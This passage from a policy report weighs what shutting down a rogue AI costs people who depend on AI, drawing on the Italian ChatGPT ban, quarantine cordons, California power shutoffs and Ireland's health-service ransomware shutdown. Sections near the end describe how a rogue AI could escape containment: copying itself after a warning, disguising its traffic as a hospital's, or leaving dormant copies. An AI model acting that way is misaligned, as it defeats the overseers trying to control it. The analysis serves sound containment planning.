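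The later version deserves more weight because it covers more people and supersedes the draft. It still doesn't show what a complete loss of AI would do, because developers could use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, throughout the ban. They could also use rival chatbots or reach ChatGPT by disguising their location, and searches for software that disguises location jumped. Disguising a location would not restore access to a model that its maker had shut down. The best-supported conclusion is that a ban on one immature tool, which users could get around, did little damage in its first week. Today's models are far more capable, so losing one could harm a beginner more.

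### Doctors working without AI

People can also lose the skills they would need if an AI stopped. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the earlier period and 22.4% in the later one. That is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to a summary by the HMP Global Learning Network. The drop remained after the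 researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors in this study still had the AI and used it for some patients, while the researchers measured how they worked without it on others. The results suggest what the first days after a shutdown might be like. If the effect is real, care at a hospital that loses its AI falls below the standard it had before it adopted the AI, and planners who count only the benefit the AI had added will underestimate the harm.

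The study compared different patients at different times, so something else that changed at the centres could have caused part of the drop. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suggested over-reliance on AI as a partial explanation. The detection rates alone cannot confirm this, or show whether the doctors would recover with practice and how quickly. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a gastroenterology journal, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" that doctors may learn from the tool over time. For now, loss of skill is a serious possibility that hospitals should test for, and the size of the drop in Poland should not be applied to other kinds of work.

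### When people lose an AI companion

Some people depend on an AI emotionally, and a replacement that does the same tasks may not help them. Replika is an app in which users talk to an AI companion they have named and shaped. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, stopped the companions from taking part in erotic role play. The app kept running and the companions kept their names, but many users felt that someone they knew had gone. Moderators of the main user forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention information.

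De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied the reaction through forum posts, surveys and experiments. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In a separate survey, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI than to their best human friend. These are self-reports from people who chose such an app, and people in distress are probably more likely to post than those who weren't upset. The study is good evidence that users grieved, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many suffered lasting harm.

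Removing one capability is normally among the mildest ways to restrict an AI, but the one Replika removed was a large part of what some users valued. A planner who looked only at the technical change would have missed most of the harm.

OpenAI met a similar reaction on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed from ChatGPT an older model with a warmer manner, GPT-4o. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. The company retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

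Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their working routines around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model also angered people and helped turn individual complaints into an organised protest. As with Replika, the posts come from the people who objected most, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings were. But they do show why a stronger model can be a poor fallback. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4o on most tests, yet some people still missed the way GPT-4o talked.

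Luka and OpenAI both calmed users by restoring some of what they had withdrawn. In March 2023, Luka restored role play to people who had joined before the change. A developer couldn't restore a rogue model, at least until it had made the model safe, and retraining might alter the personality people missed. These users would need some other form of support.

### Driverless cars that stopped in traffic

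Unlike a chatbot, a driverless car can block an ambulance when it stops working. In August 2023, about ten cars run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and held up traffic. Cruise said a music festival across the city had overloaded the phone network its staff used to reach the cars. By then, the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way.

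A much larger failure followed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions across the city. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply. Waymo paused the service, sent the cars back to its depots in groups and resumed rides the next day.

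Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic signals that had lost power that day, so the driving software mostly coped. The bottleneck was human help. Waymo had enough staff to help an occasional car, but the power cut left much of the fleet needing help with the same problem at once. A fallback that relies on people could fail in the same way during a deliberate shutdown, when every user needs help at the same time.

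A driverless car can injure someone even when it is moving to a safe place. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still struck her. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had programmed this manoeuvre to get the car out of traffic after a crash, which would have been sensible in most cases. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Riders in the affected cities still had taxis and buses.

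### The missing case: an essential service

In nearly all of these cases, people had a working alternative. Fable's users had Opus 4.8, Italian programmers had Copilot, and patients in Poland had a trained doctor operating the camera. Companion users were the main exception, because they had lost a particular personality. The operators were also in control throughout. They knew which system to switch off, could switch it back on, and did not have to worry that it would resist.

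None of the AI systems was running an essential service by itself. Nobody has yet measured what happens when a hospital abruptly loses an AI that monitors its patients at night, or when a water company loses one that controls its pumps. Such services may tolerate only minutes of outage, so we can't assume their losses would be as low as those in June. The many outages of ordinary hospital computers are a closer comparison, but staff were not usually relying on those computers to make decisions.

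The existing studies also reveal little about what happens when everyone moves to the same fallback. Hua notes that the arrival of Fable's users could have made Opus 4.8 slower. Her control group also used Opus 4.8, so her comparison would not have shown a slowdown that affected everyone equally. For an essential service, overloading the fallback could matter more than its quality. A second AI supplier may be able to take on one hospital overnight, but not every hospital that used the first supplier.

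## What did quarantine cordons do to the people inside them?

Public health has a much longer history than AI of containing threats in ways that harm bystanders. Its least selective tool is the cordon, a guarded line that keeps everyone in an area from leaving, infected or not. Officials tend to use one when they know roughly where a disease is but not who has it. An operator has a similar problem when they know a rogue AI is somewhere in a network but not which machines it is on.

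A cordon confines healthy people along with the sick, whereas isolation confines only the sick. A cordon can hold back a disease whose carriers nobody has found yet, but it may also infect healthy people by shutting them in with the disease. The federal judge William Morrow explained in *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al* (1900) that American health officers normally closed off only the house, ship or railway car where someone was sick, to "confine the disease to the smallest possible number of people".

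### San Francisco's Chinatown, 1900

San Francisco closed off its Chinatown twice in 1900 over fears of bubonic plague. The first cordon, in March, ended within three days because residents and some community leaders opposed it, according to The Washington Times (2014). House-to-house inspections were available as a narrower measure. Kinyoun (1900), the federal quarantine officer for the port, reported by telegram that month that the city's board of health had taken two weeks to agree to them and had no funds.

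In mid-May, after four more deaths, officials began urging Chinese residents to accept an experimental vaccine. Few did, so officials barred Chinese residents from leaving the city without a certificate of inoculation. The rule confined about 25,000 people in a city of 350,000, while everyone who wasn't Asian could still come and go. Morrow (1900) struck it down in *Wong Wai v. Williamson* on 28 May. The board's lawyers had suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese people were more likely to catch plague. The vaccine was also the wrong one for people leaving an infected place, because the US surgeon general's own instructions reserved it for people who had not yet been exposed and warned that it could kill someone already infected.

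The next day the board ordered police to seal off 12 blocks of Chinatown immediately. More than 10,000 people lived there. The board's evidence was nine deaths over three months, which its doctors attributed to plague after examining tissue and infecting animals with it. Other doctors disputed the diagnosis, and nobody had found a living patient. By the board's account, the deaths had occurred in only seven or eight of the 12 blocks.

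Food still reached the district, but people lost their trade and their freedom to leave. Jew Ho, who brought the second case, ran a grocery on Stockton Street and could no longer serve his many customers outside the cordon. He also alleged that officials kept out doctors hired by Chinese residents while letting other residents' doctors through. The cordon ran behind certain buildings, so on one stretch of Stockton Street it excluded two properties belonging to non-Chinese people but enclosed their Chinese neighbours.

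Morrow ended the cordon on 15 June for two reasons. He found it unreasonable because letting 10,000 people mix behind a line would be more likely to spread the disease than to contain it. He also found that it discriminated against Chinese residents, contrary to the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The board could still quarantine any house it had reason to think was infected, and patients could keep their own doctors.

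Morrow said he personally doubted there was any plague in the city, though he left that question to the board. He was wrong. *Annotations* (1902), published in a British medical journal, reported that plague had been present all along, with more than 30 cases in seven months and as many deaths. Plague doesn't kill everyone it infects, so the journal inferred that people were hiding all but the hopeless cases, a sign of strong public feeling against health controls. Chinatown's residents had good reason to hide them. In Honolulu, officials fighting plague had left 8,000 people homeless by burning houses, as *Plague in Honolulu* (1900) reported that March.

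The ruling has held up better than the judge's diagnosis because it didn't depend on the diagnosis being right. Even if plague caused all nine deaths, the cordon was a poor way to stop it, because people usually catch bubonic plague from the fleas of infected rats, and a police line doesn't stop rats.

### West Point, Monrovia, 2014

During the West African Ebola epidemic, Liberia's government opened a holding centre for suspected patients in West Point, a crowded coastal slum in the capital, Monrovia. According to The New York Times' *Liberia’s Military Tries to Remedy Tension Over Ebola Quarantine*, the government did not have the community's consent, and residents feared that it was bringing the disease to them. On 16 August 2014 a crowd stormed the centre. According to WGBH's *Calm After Ebola Storm* (2014), 17 patients fled and people carried off mattresses and blankets that could have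 been contaminated.

The government sealed off the whole neighbourhood overnight, on 20 August. It planned to keep the cordon for 21 days, the longest it can take for symptoms to appear after exposure to Ebola. WGBH put the number of people inside at 50,000, DW's *Monrovians protest quarantine* (2014) at 75,000, and Time at 80,000. With estimates that far apart, it would have been hard even to know how much food to send.

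The danger was real because people in West Point lived close together with little running water, and Monrovia's main Ebola treatment centre was full. But Time reported that the health ministry would not say how many suspected or confirmed cases the district had. The information minister said the 17 patients had been found and taken to a clinic, but a doctor at the clinic denied it. Onishi (2014) reports that the army had pressed for the cordon. The New York Times' *Inquiry Faults Liberia Force That Fired on Protesters* reports that international Ebola experts and the government's own health officials had advised against it. The World Health Organization's representative had warned that the cordon would work only if the community agreed, but nobody had sought its agreement.

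On the first morning, residents saw the local commissioner trying to leave with her family. Some threw stones at the police and others tried to cross the barricades. Security forces opened fire and hit a teenager, Shacki Kamara, in the legs. A photographer tried to get an ambulance for him, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *In Riots Sparked By An Ebola Quarantine* (2014), but Kamara died of blood loss and shock. The army insisted its soldiers had fired only into the air. Liberia's human rights commission rejected this, and a disciplinary board later found two soldiers guilty of assault and arbitrary use of force, according to VOA.

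The police commissioner did not explain until later that day that residents would receive food and visits from health teams. A photograph in the Las Vegas Sun (2014) shows that soldiers were guarding a food distribution point by the second day. *Ebola quarantine lifted on Liberia's West Point* (Kpadeh, 2014) reports that when the president visited, residents complained to her that food prices had risen sharply. Some people left, including a homeless 15-year-old who told Time that he had paid a soldier 150 Liberian dollars, about $1.77, to let him out.

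The government lifted the cordon after ten days, less than half the planned time, though the information minister still defended it. There is no good way to tell whether it slowed Ebola, because the ministry had published no comparable case numbers for the district. But if a homeless boy could afford the bribe, the cordon probably didn't stop many people who were determined to cross it.

A smaller cordon in the same country went much better. Mawah, a village of about 800 people, had 22 Ebola cases in September and early October 2014, 19 of them fatal. *Community Quarantine to Interrupt Ebola Virus Transmission* (Nyenswah, Blackley and colleagues, 2015) describes how a local doctor spent more than a week discussing a cordon with the chief and elders before it began on 1 October. The elders pointed out that the village's clinic had closed and that its rice fields were across the river, so officials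 let farmers cross each morning and return each evening. Two approved canoe pilots took them across and turned away anyone with symptoms. Officials chained the other canoes to trees.

Mawah reported no new cases after 2 October. The researchers don't credit the cordon with this, because ambulances took about two dozen people with symptoms out of the village in the cordon's first two days. Even here, supplies came late. The clinic reopened on 11 October and a 45-day food ration arrived on 12 October.

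### Melbourne's public housing towers, 2020

At 4:08 p.m. on 4 July 2020, the premier of the Australian state of Victoria announced that about 3,000 people in nine public housing towers in Melbourne had to stay in their flats, starting immediately. Most residents found out when they saw police surrounding their buildings. The Victorian Ombudsman's *Investigation into the detention and treatment of public housing residents* (2020) reconstructs how this happened.

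By late on 3 July, health officials had linked almost two dozen confirmed COVID-19 cases to three of the towers. The deputy chief health officer was "terrified" of how fast the virus could spread in them. At 11 a.m. the next day, she and other senior officials agreed on a quarantine plan, which they expected to begin about 36 hours later. A cabinet committee met at 1:45 p.m. and appears to have brought the start forward, although the government withheld the papers that would show whether it did. Officials emailed the orders to the deputy chief health officer while she was on the way to the press conference. She had less than 15 minutes to consider them, along with a 15-page human rights assessment that did not explain why residents could not be warned.

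The first days were chaotic, and some people ran out of food and medication. No qualified interpreters were at the towers on the first evening, although many residents spoke little English. Written explanations in other languages reached them only on the fifth and sixth days. At 33 Alfred Street, the worst-affected tower, nobody could exercise outdoors for the first week. Workers then put up a fenced exercise area, which residents compared to a cage, and quickly took it down.

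Emergency medical care was generally adequate, but people had serious trouble getting prescription medicine. Requests passed through a chain of agencies before reaching a pharmacy, and some that seemed urgent were delayed or neglected. Relatives and volunteers had to collect the medicine instead.

The government ended the lockdown of eight of the towers after five days. It kept the more than 400 residents of 33 Alfred Street, where 11% had by then tested positive, inside for another nine days. The Ombudsman, Deborah Glass, found that the lockdown had halted the rapid growth of cases in that building. She also concluded that detaining its residents on 4 July appeared to be contrary to law, because the harm of starting without preparation was foreseeable. The government disagreed, and the Journal quotes the housing minister, Richard Wynne, as replying, "We make no apology for saving people's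 lives."

Wynne's reply doesn't really answer Glass's criticism, which was mainly about how abruptly the lockdown began. The deputy chief health officer, who had signed the orders, told the inquiry she was not convinced a day's delay would have made a "hugely significant" difference to containing the outbreak. If she was right, a day of preparation could have prevented much of the suffering without greatly weakening containment, though this is one expert's judgement in hindsight.

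### Wuhan, 2020

The cordon around Wuhan enclosed a city of 11 million people. Chinese authorities announced it in the early hours of 23 January 2020 and closed the airport and railway stations that morning. It lasted until April. Several research groups have estimated how much it slowed the spread of COVID-19, and one has counted deaths from other causes.

Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, simulated the epidemic with and without the Wuhan travel ban, across more than 3,200 local populations connected by air and ground travel. They estimated that by the day before the ban began, Wuhan already had about 118,000 infections and the rest of mainland China had about 7,500. The ban therefore made no noticeable difference inside Wuhan and delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only about three days. It helped other countries more, reducing the number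 of infected travellers arriving from China by 77% in early February. But that number began to climb again within two to three weeks, as other Chinese cities became sources of infection.

The delay was short because the epidemic was growing so fast. In the model, infections doubled about every 4.2 days, so even halving the number of infections outside Wuhan would delay the epidemic by only about 4.2 days.

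This also helps reconcile the estimate with one that sounds far more favourable. *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that without the ban there would have been 118% more cases in the following week. At the doubling time above, that increase corresponds to a delay of just under five days. Timing also mattered. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review, cites evidence that cities which restricted travel before detecting their first case later had fewer cases than those which waited.

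Besides closing Wuhan, China shut public transport and entertainment venues and banned gatherings. In *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, Tian and colleagues found that the travel restrictions came too late to stop the virus from reaching 262 cities within 28 days, but that the combined measures prevented hundreds of thousands of infections. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reducing contact between people, wherever they were, and much less from the cordon around Wuhan.

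*Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths in the first three months of 2020 with those in the same months of 2019. Wuhan recorded 5,954 more deaths in 2020, of which 4,573 were from pneumonia, mostly due to COVID-19. The other 1,381 had a range of causes, especially diabetes and heart disease linked to high blood pressure. Deaths from diabetes rose from 517 to 780 and suicides from 129 to 231, while road deaths fell from 250 to 90.

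For causes other than pneumonia, fewer people died in hospital and more died outside it. Liu and colleagues think people couldn't get hospital treatment or were afraid to seek it. In China, patients with long-term illnesses get much of their routine care from hospitals, so they also had trouble obtaining drugs such as insulin.

The cordon probably did not cause all 1,381 extra deaths, some of which may have been undiagnosed cases of COVID-19. The whole city was inside the cordon, but about 1,100 of the deaths were in the six central districts, where the outbreak was worst, and fewer than 300 were in the seven suburban districts. This suggests that overwhelmed hospitals caused many of the deaths. Outside Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, people also lived under restrictions, but hospitals had few COVID-19 patients. Overall death rates there did not rise, and the death rate from pneumonia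 was 47% lower than predicted. In Hubei outside Wuhan, the overall death rate was also about as predicted, but the suicide rate was 62% higher than predicted.

These results come from death registries run largely by the agency that employs many of the researchers, and they cover too short a period to include deaths from cancers diagnosed late. As a rough comparison, if the combined measures prevented at least 200,000 infections and one in a hundred of those people would have died, the measures saved at least 2,000 lives. That is more than the whole increase in deaths from other causes in Wuhan, and the real number saved could be much larger. But this comparison supports the measures as a whole, and the travel ban contributed only a small part of the benefit.

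### What made the harm worse

Much of the harm from sudden cordons came from officials being unprepared. Warning residents early is risky, since some may leave before the cordon closes and take the disease with them. But officials can find interpreters, order food and brief pharmacies before they announce anything. Five hours before the announcement in Melbourne, officials had discussed how to support residents, but many of the arrangements were still not in place when the cordon was announced.

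Irregular supplies also weakened containment. For *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia* (2015), Pellecchia, Crestani and colleagues held focus groups with 432 people and interviewed 30 more about quarantine and other measures. Participants said food and water arrived so irregularly that people had to break quarantine to get them. Feeding people therefore helps keep a cordon closed. Authorities also owe it to those they confine, an obligation that ethicists call reciprocity. Shortages can also spread beyond the quarantined area. *A qualitative study to understand how Ebola Virus Disease affected nutrition* reports that roadblocks and quarantines in Sierra Leone disrupted the whole chain from farm to market.

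Planners who focus on one disease can easily forget that people will still have other emergencies. Pellecchia and colleagues found that quarantined Liberians hid easily treatable illnesses and turned to informal drug sellers, who could move around more freely than medical staff. Residents at 33 Alfred Street could ask to leave on compassionate grounds, but nobody formally told them how.

Unequal treatment made people less willing to cooperate. People living across the road from 33 Alfred Street had nearly eight hours to prepare for their own, milder restrictions. Glass wrote that it was "unimaginable" that police would have treated a luxury apartment block the same way. In one Liberian village, residents blamed Ebola on neighbours from the Fula minority, whom they saw as foreign. An unfair cordon can also fail to contain disease. If plague had reached one of the two exempted buildings on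 Stockton Street, it would already have been outside the cordon.

Pellecchia and colleagues also describe a gentler approach near Mount Barclay, outside central Monrovia, where 52 people who had been in contact with two Ebola patients agreed to be available every day for a temperature check. They could still go out for food and work, and they kept their neighbours' support. The study did not measure infections, so it can't show that this was safe. Someone who fell ill at work could have infected others. But the approach kept these people in touch with health workers, which coercion in West Point had made harder.

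### How far the comparison with AI holds

A cordon traps people near a hazard, while an AI shutdown takes away a service they use. Losing a monitoring system does not make people more exposed to the rogue AI, and a hospital that loses one may be able to send its patients elsewhere, unless the shutdown has hit every other hospital too. Morrow's worry that confinement would spread the disease therefore doesn't apply to most shutdowns, but it does apply when an operator cuts off part of a network with the AI still inside, because the machines in that part that the AI has not yet reached remain exposed to it.

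The more important difference is that an AI, unlike a pathogen, can plan. If it has access to the news, it could respond to a public warning by copying itself elsewhere, so the 36 hours that Melbourne's officials expected to have might be far too long. Exemptions are also riskier, because an AI could try to disguise its traffic as a hospital's if a network connection is left open for one. Much of the preparation would therefore have to happen long before anyone suspects a particular system, when discussing it wouldn't reveal that a shutdown is coming.

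Disease control also has a clearer end than AI containment. Someone exposed to Ebola is considered free of infection after 21 days without symptoms, but no waiting period can show that a computer is free of a dormant copy of an AI. Lifting restrictions while a threat is still circulating can do great harm. China ended its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, and about 90% of people on the mainland were infected in the wave that followed. *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, a systematic review, found four national estimates of the excess deaths, ranging from 0.71 million to 1.87 million.

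Lateness would probably weaken a shutdown of a rogue AI even more than it weakened Wuhan's cordon. Software can copy itself in far less than the four days it took infections to double, so closing a whole region after the AI has left could do its full harm to the people who depend on AI there and gain only a few hours. Those hours would help if operators elsewhere used them to change passwords or disconnect vulnerable machines. Otherwise, the case for such a late and broad shutdown is weak.

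People would also have similar reasons to get round a shutdown. Italians looked for ways round the 2023 ChatGPT ban, though they had lost only a convenience. A hospital that has lost its overnight monitoring has a much stronger reason to reconnect a machine before anyone has cleared it. A company that expects to lose its whole system if it reports an intrusion may keep quiet, as families in San Francisco apparently did about plague. People would have less to lose by reporting an intrusion if they were promised a working fallback.

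Morrow's objection to drawing lines by group also applies to AI containment. The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos singled out foreign nationals, although the prompts that got around Fable's safeguards would have worked for anyone. The government could argue that it feared foreign misuse most, which is at least a claim about risk, while San Francisco's board had no evidence for its claim. But a restriction based on which machines the AI has reached, or which accounts it is using, would be easier to justify and would usually cut off fewer people unconnected to the danger.

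## What happens when power, phones or hospital computers are switched off on purpose?

Power companies, grid operators and health services have all switched off essential services to prevent something worse. As in an AI shutdown, the harm comes from losing a service. Some had lists of people or sites to protect, but these often failed.

### California's wildfire shutoffs, October 2019

Power lines can start fires when strong wind knocks them down or blows branches onto them. In November 2018, a worn line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), northern California's main electricity company, started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. A utility can prevent such a fire by cutting the power before the wind arrives, which Californians call a public safety power shutoff.

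Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) deliberately cut power on an unprecedented scale in October 2019. It cut off about 729,000 customer accounts in 35 California counties in a shutoff that lasted from 9 to 12 October, according to the *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021) from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's power companies. One account can serve a whole household, and the CPUC (2019) estimated that the shutoff affected two million people. PG&E ordered two more shutoffs that month, the larger of which hit more than 940,000 accounts. Many customers had no power for nearly a week.

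The commission had been developing rules for these shutoffs since 2009. A utility had to identify the dangers of cutting the power and weigh them against the danger of fire. It could go ahead only as a last resort, after considering the alternatives.

The utilities studied the fire risk closely but barely considered the harm an outage could do. The CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) found that California's three largest utilities had largely failed to identify even obvious risks, such as those to people who depend on electricity for medical reasons. According to local power agencies that took part in the inquiry, PG&E's reports gave the number of customers who would lose power but no estimate of what might happen to them. The consumer group TURN asked PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric for their calculations and concluded that neither had done a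 cost-benefit analysis. The commission thought this might have led to more shutoffs than necessary, but it could not say how many because nobody had worked out which ones were worthwhile.

The benefit of the shutoffs is hard to measure because there is no record of the fires they prevented. They did not prevent every fire. The Kincade Fire, California's largest that year, started on 23 October at a high-voltage PG&E line that the company had left on while switching off smaller lines nearby.

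There is better evidence of harm to older people. On the days when shutoffs affected the largest share of a county's households, people aged 65 and over made about 15 more emergency department visits per 100,000 than on days without a shutoff (95% confidence interval 9 to 21), an increase of roughly 10% on their average rate. Young children's visits did not change, and the increase for all ages together was small enough to be chance. Smaller shutoffs had no such effect, perhaps because people could still reach a pharmacy or a relative with power. These figures are county averages and are not adjusted for fires burning at the time, so smoke may have caused some of the visits.

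### The register of medically dependent customers

To find the people most at risk, the utilities relied on Medical Baseline, a programme that gives customers with certain medical conditions extra energy at a lower rate. The programme was designed for billing, which explains much of what went wrong.

People had to apply to join Medical Baseline, so it missed anyone who didn't know about the discount or didn't need it. The CPUC's *Resolution E-5169* warns that people who qualify but haven't enrolled may not get proper notice of a shutoff. The programme also covered people with very different needs. According to local governments, Southern California Edison had not marked which of its Medical Baseline customers used electricity for life support. Someone who could manage for a day without air conditioning therefore looked the same as someone on a ventilator with a battery that lasted a few hours.

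Registers elsewhere have similar gaps. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports a survey in which only 40% of households with someone on powered medical equipment said that person was registered with a utility to receive warnings. The sample was small, with 77 such households, but a register could miss more than half of the people who need it without the utility noticing. Australian rules go beyond warnings and restrict companies from disconnecting registered life-support customers, but *Keeping the power on to home medical devices* describes the Australian registers as unlikely to be complete, partly because people who borrow equipment for two or three days may not bother to apply.

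### Who missed the warnings

PG&E gave no warning to about 50,000 customers across the three shutoffs, including about 1,100 on Medical Baseline. The commission's Public Advocates Office, which represents consumers, counted 14,000 cases in 2019 in which PG&E or Southern California Edison gave Medical Baseline customers late, inadequate or no notice. It counted the same customer again for each shutoff.

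Most of the causes were clerical. TURN pointed out that PG&E had known in September that it lacked contact details for up to 5% of its customers. In other cases PG&E had the details, but its records did not link the customer to the right transformer, or the customer was temporarily on a different circuit. PG&E argued that it had missed fewer than 3% of those affected. The commission replied that 50,000 was still a substantial number, and that PG&E had not shown it was impossible to reach the 1,100.

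Local officials could have reached some of these people in person. San José had staff ready to knock on doors, but PG&E insisted on sending the names through the county, and the city received them 30 minutes before the power went off. CapRadio reported that PG&E refused to give many counties its list of medically vulnerable customers unless they signed a non-disclosure agreement, although the commission had told the company to release it. Medical privacy is a good reason to be careful with such a list, but PG&E and the counties could have settled the terms months earlier.

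Other warnings depended on services that failed during the shutoff. PG&E's messages directed people to its website, which was down or not working properly for most of the first shutoff. In Acton, a rural community in Los Angeles County, residents told the commission that Southern California Edison's shutoffs had also knocked out mobile phones, landlines and the internet, in some places for days. Before the fire season, they had asked the company how to heat their homes and pump water from their wells during a long outage, and it had suggested only that they install a generator.

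### What the regulator changed

The commission penalised PG&E $106 million, but the company had already credited $86 million of this to customers' bills. Much of the remaining $20 million also went to customers as credit, and $1.4 million went to a programme that helps disabled people get backup batteries. According to PG&E, the commission gave its final approval in September 2021.

The commission also made a less visible change that may matter more, barring all three utilities from using customers' rates to recover the revenue they lose during a shutoff. Each shutoff now costs the utility money, which gives it a reason to check whether the shutoff is needed. The loss could also tempt a utility to leave a dangerous line on, although causing a deadly fire would cost it far more.

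The utilities must also contact every Medical Baseline customer, and everyone else who needs electricity to stay alive, at least once a year to ask for a second way to reach them. Rules adopted that June also require the utilities to share their lists of critical facilities with local governments on request, according to *CPUC Issues Decision on PSPS Mitigation for Utilities* (2021), a bulletin from the counties' association, CSAC.

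Some warnings still weren't sent after this. The CPUC's *Resolution SED-12* (2024) counts 146,110 notifications that PG&E failed to send across five shutoffs in 2021, about a quarter of them advance warnings. In one of those shutoffs, PG&E failed to notify 58 Medical Baseline customers. The regulator found no evidence that the missed notices had harmed anyone. The resolution lists another 4,272 missed notifications for 2022 and 2023. PG&E also ordered far fewer shutoffs in those years, so the drop doesn't prove that the lists improved. More Californians lost power this way in 2019 than in the next four years combined.

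### Texas, February 2021

California's utilities had days to plan. In Texas, the grid operator had minutes.

The supply of power on an electricity grid has to match demand almost exactly at every moment. When supply falls short, the alternating current slows below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it slows too much, power stations disconnect to protect their own equipment, which makes the shortage worse and can bring down the whole grid. To prevent this, the grid operator can order load shedding, in which local utilities cut off enough customers to restore the balance.

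A severe freeze in mid-February 2021 disabled power stations across Texas just as people turned up their heating. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand the Texas grid had ever met, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the grid reliability body (NERC). Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles a second for more than four minutes. Had it stayed that low for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid could have shut down and taken weeks to restart.

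The grid operator, ERCOT, therefore had little choice but to cut customers' power, by 20,000 megawatts at the peak. American City and County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

These were supposed to be rotating blackouts, in which a utility cuts power to one group of circuits for a short time and then moves on to the next. Utilities leave out the circuits that serve hospitals and other critical sites. Everyone else on those circuits keeps power too, so the entire cut falls on the remaining circuits. In February the cut was so large that many utilities had no other circuits left to cut instead. Some homes had no power for days, while the lights stayed on in empty office buildings in central Austin.

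The lists also left out sites that the grid needed. Texas gets much of its electricity from natural gas, and many of the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply it run on electricity. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the inquiry's preliminary findings, reports that most of the gas production and processing facilities it surveyed were not listed as critical or otherwise protected. When utilities cut off these facilities, less gas reached the power stations, which then produced less electricity.

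Gas companies had to apply for protection from blackouts, and many didn't know they could. Some gas sites had joined a scheme that paid large customers to go without power in an emergency. ERCOT had not expected its blackouts to affect gas facilities, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary from an association of Minnesota utilities.

The inquiry could not work out how much this deepened the shortage because so many of the critical gas sites had never been identified, according to MMUA. This was probably not the main cause, though. FERC found that 60% of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems were already in trouble by 14 February, before the blackouts began. Ice had also brought down power lines to gas sites, and some wells had frozen.

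The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. Others died because an illness got worse, or from carbon monoxide poisoning after trying to heat their homes with generators, grills or cars. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in Texas that week with the number expected and estimated about 700 extra deaths, with a range of roughly 430 to 980. The official count depends on a doctor or coroner linking a death to the storm, so it could easily miss someone with heart disease who died in a freezing house. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth but much less precise.

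Neither number measures the harm done by load shedding. Some victims would have died of the cold even with the power on, and others lost power because of broken lines. Without load shedding, the whole grid might have failed and far more people might have died. Better planning could have prevented the deaths that resulted from cutting off gas supplies and from leaving the same homes without power for days.

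An AI shutdown could go wrong in the same way if it cut off something the response depended on, such as the login system that engineers need to restart a hospital's software. A list of protected services that included only hospitals would leave out that login system.

### Ireland's health service, May 2021

In the early hours of 14 May 2021, criminals began encrypting computers at Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), using ransomware called Conti. Ransomware locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The attackers had entered the network eight weeks earlier, when an employee opened an infected email attachment.

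The HSE responded by switching off all its computer systems and disconnecting the national health network from the internet. It did this to contain the attack and find out how far it had spread, according to the official post-incident review by the consultancy PwC (2021). The network had few internal barriers, so staff could not quickly isolate the infected part. An operator might also shut everything down if nobody could locate a rogue AI.

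The shutdown cut off the attackers' access, but staff also immediately lost every system the HSE provided, including patient records and laboratory systems, and went back to pen and paper. The Stack, citing the review, reports that 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. The Rotunda, a large maternity hospital in Dublin, cancelled most outpatient visits for women less than 36 weeks pregnant. COVID-19 vaccinations went ahead.

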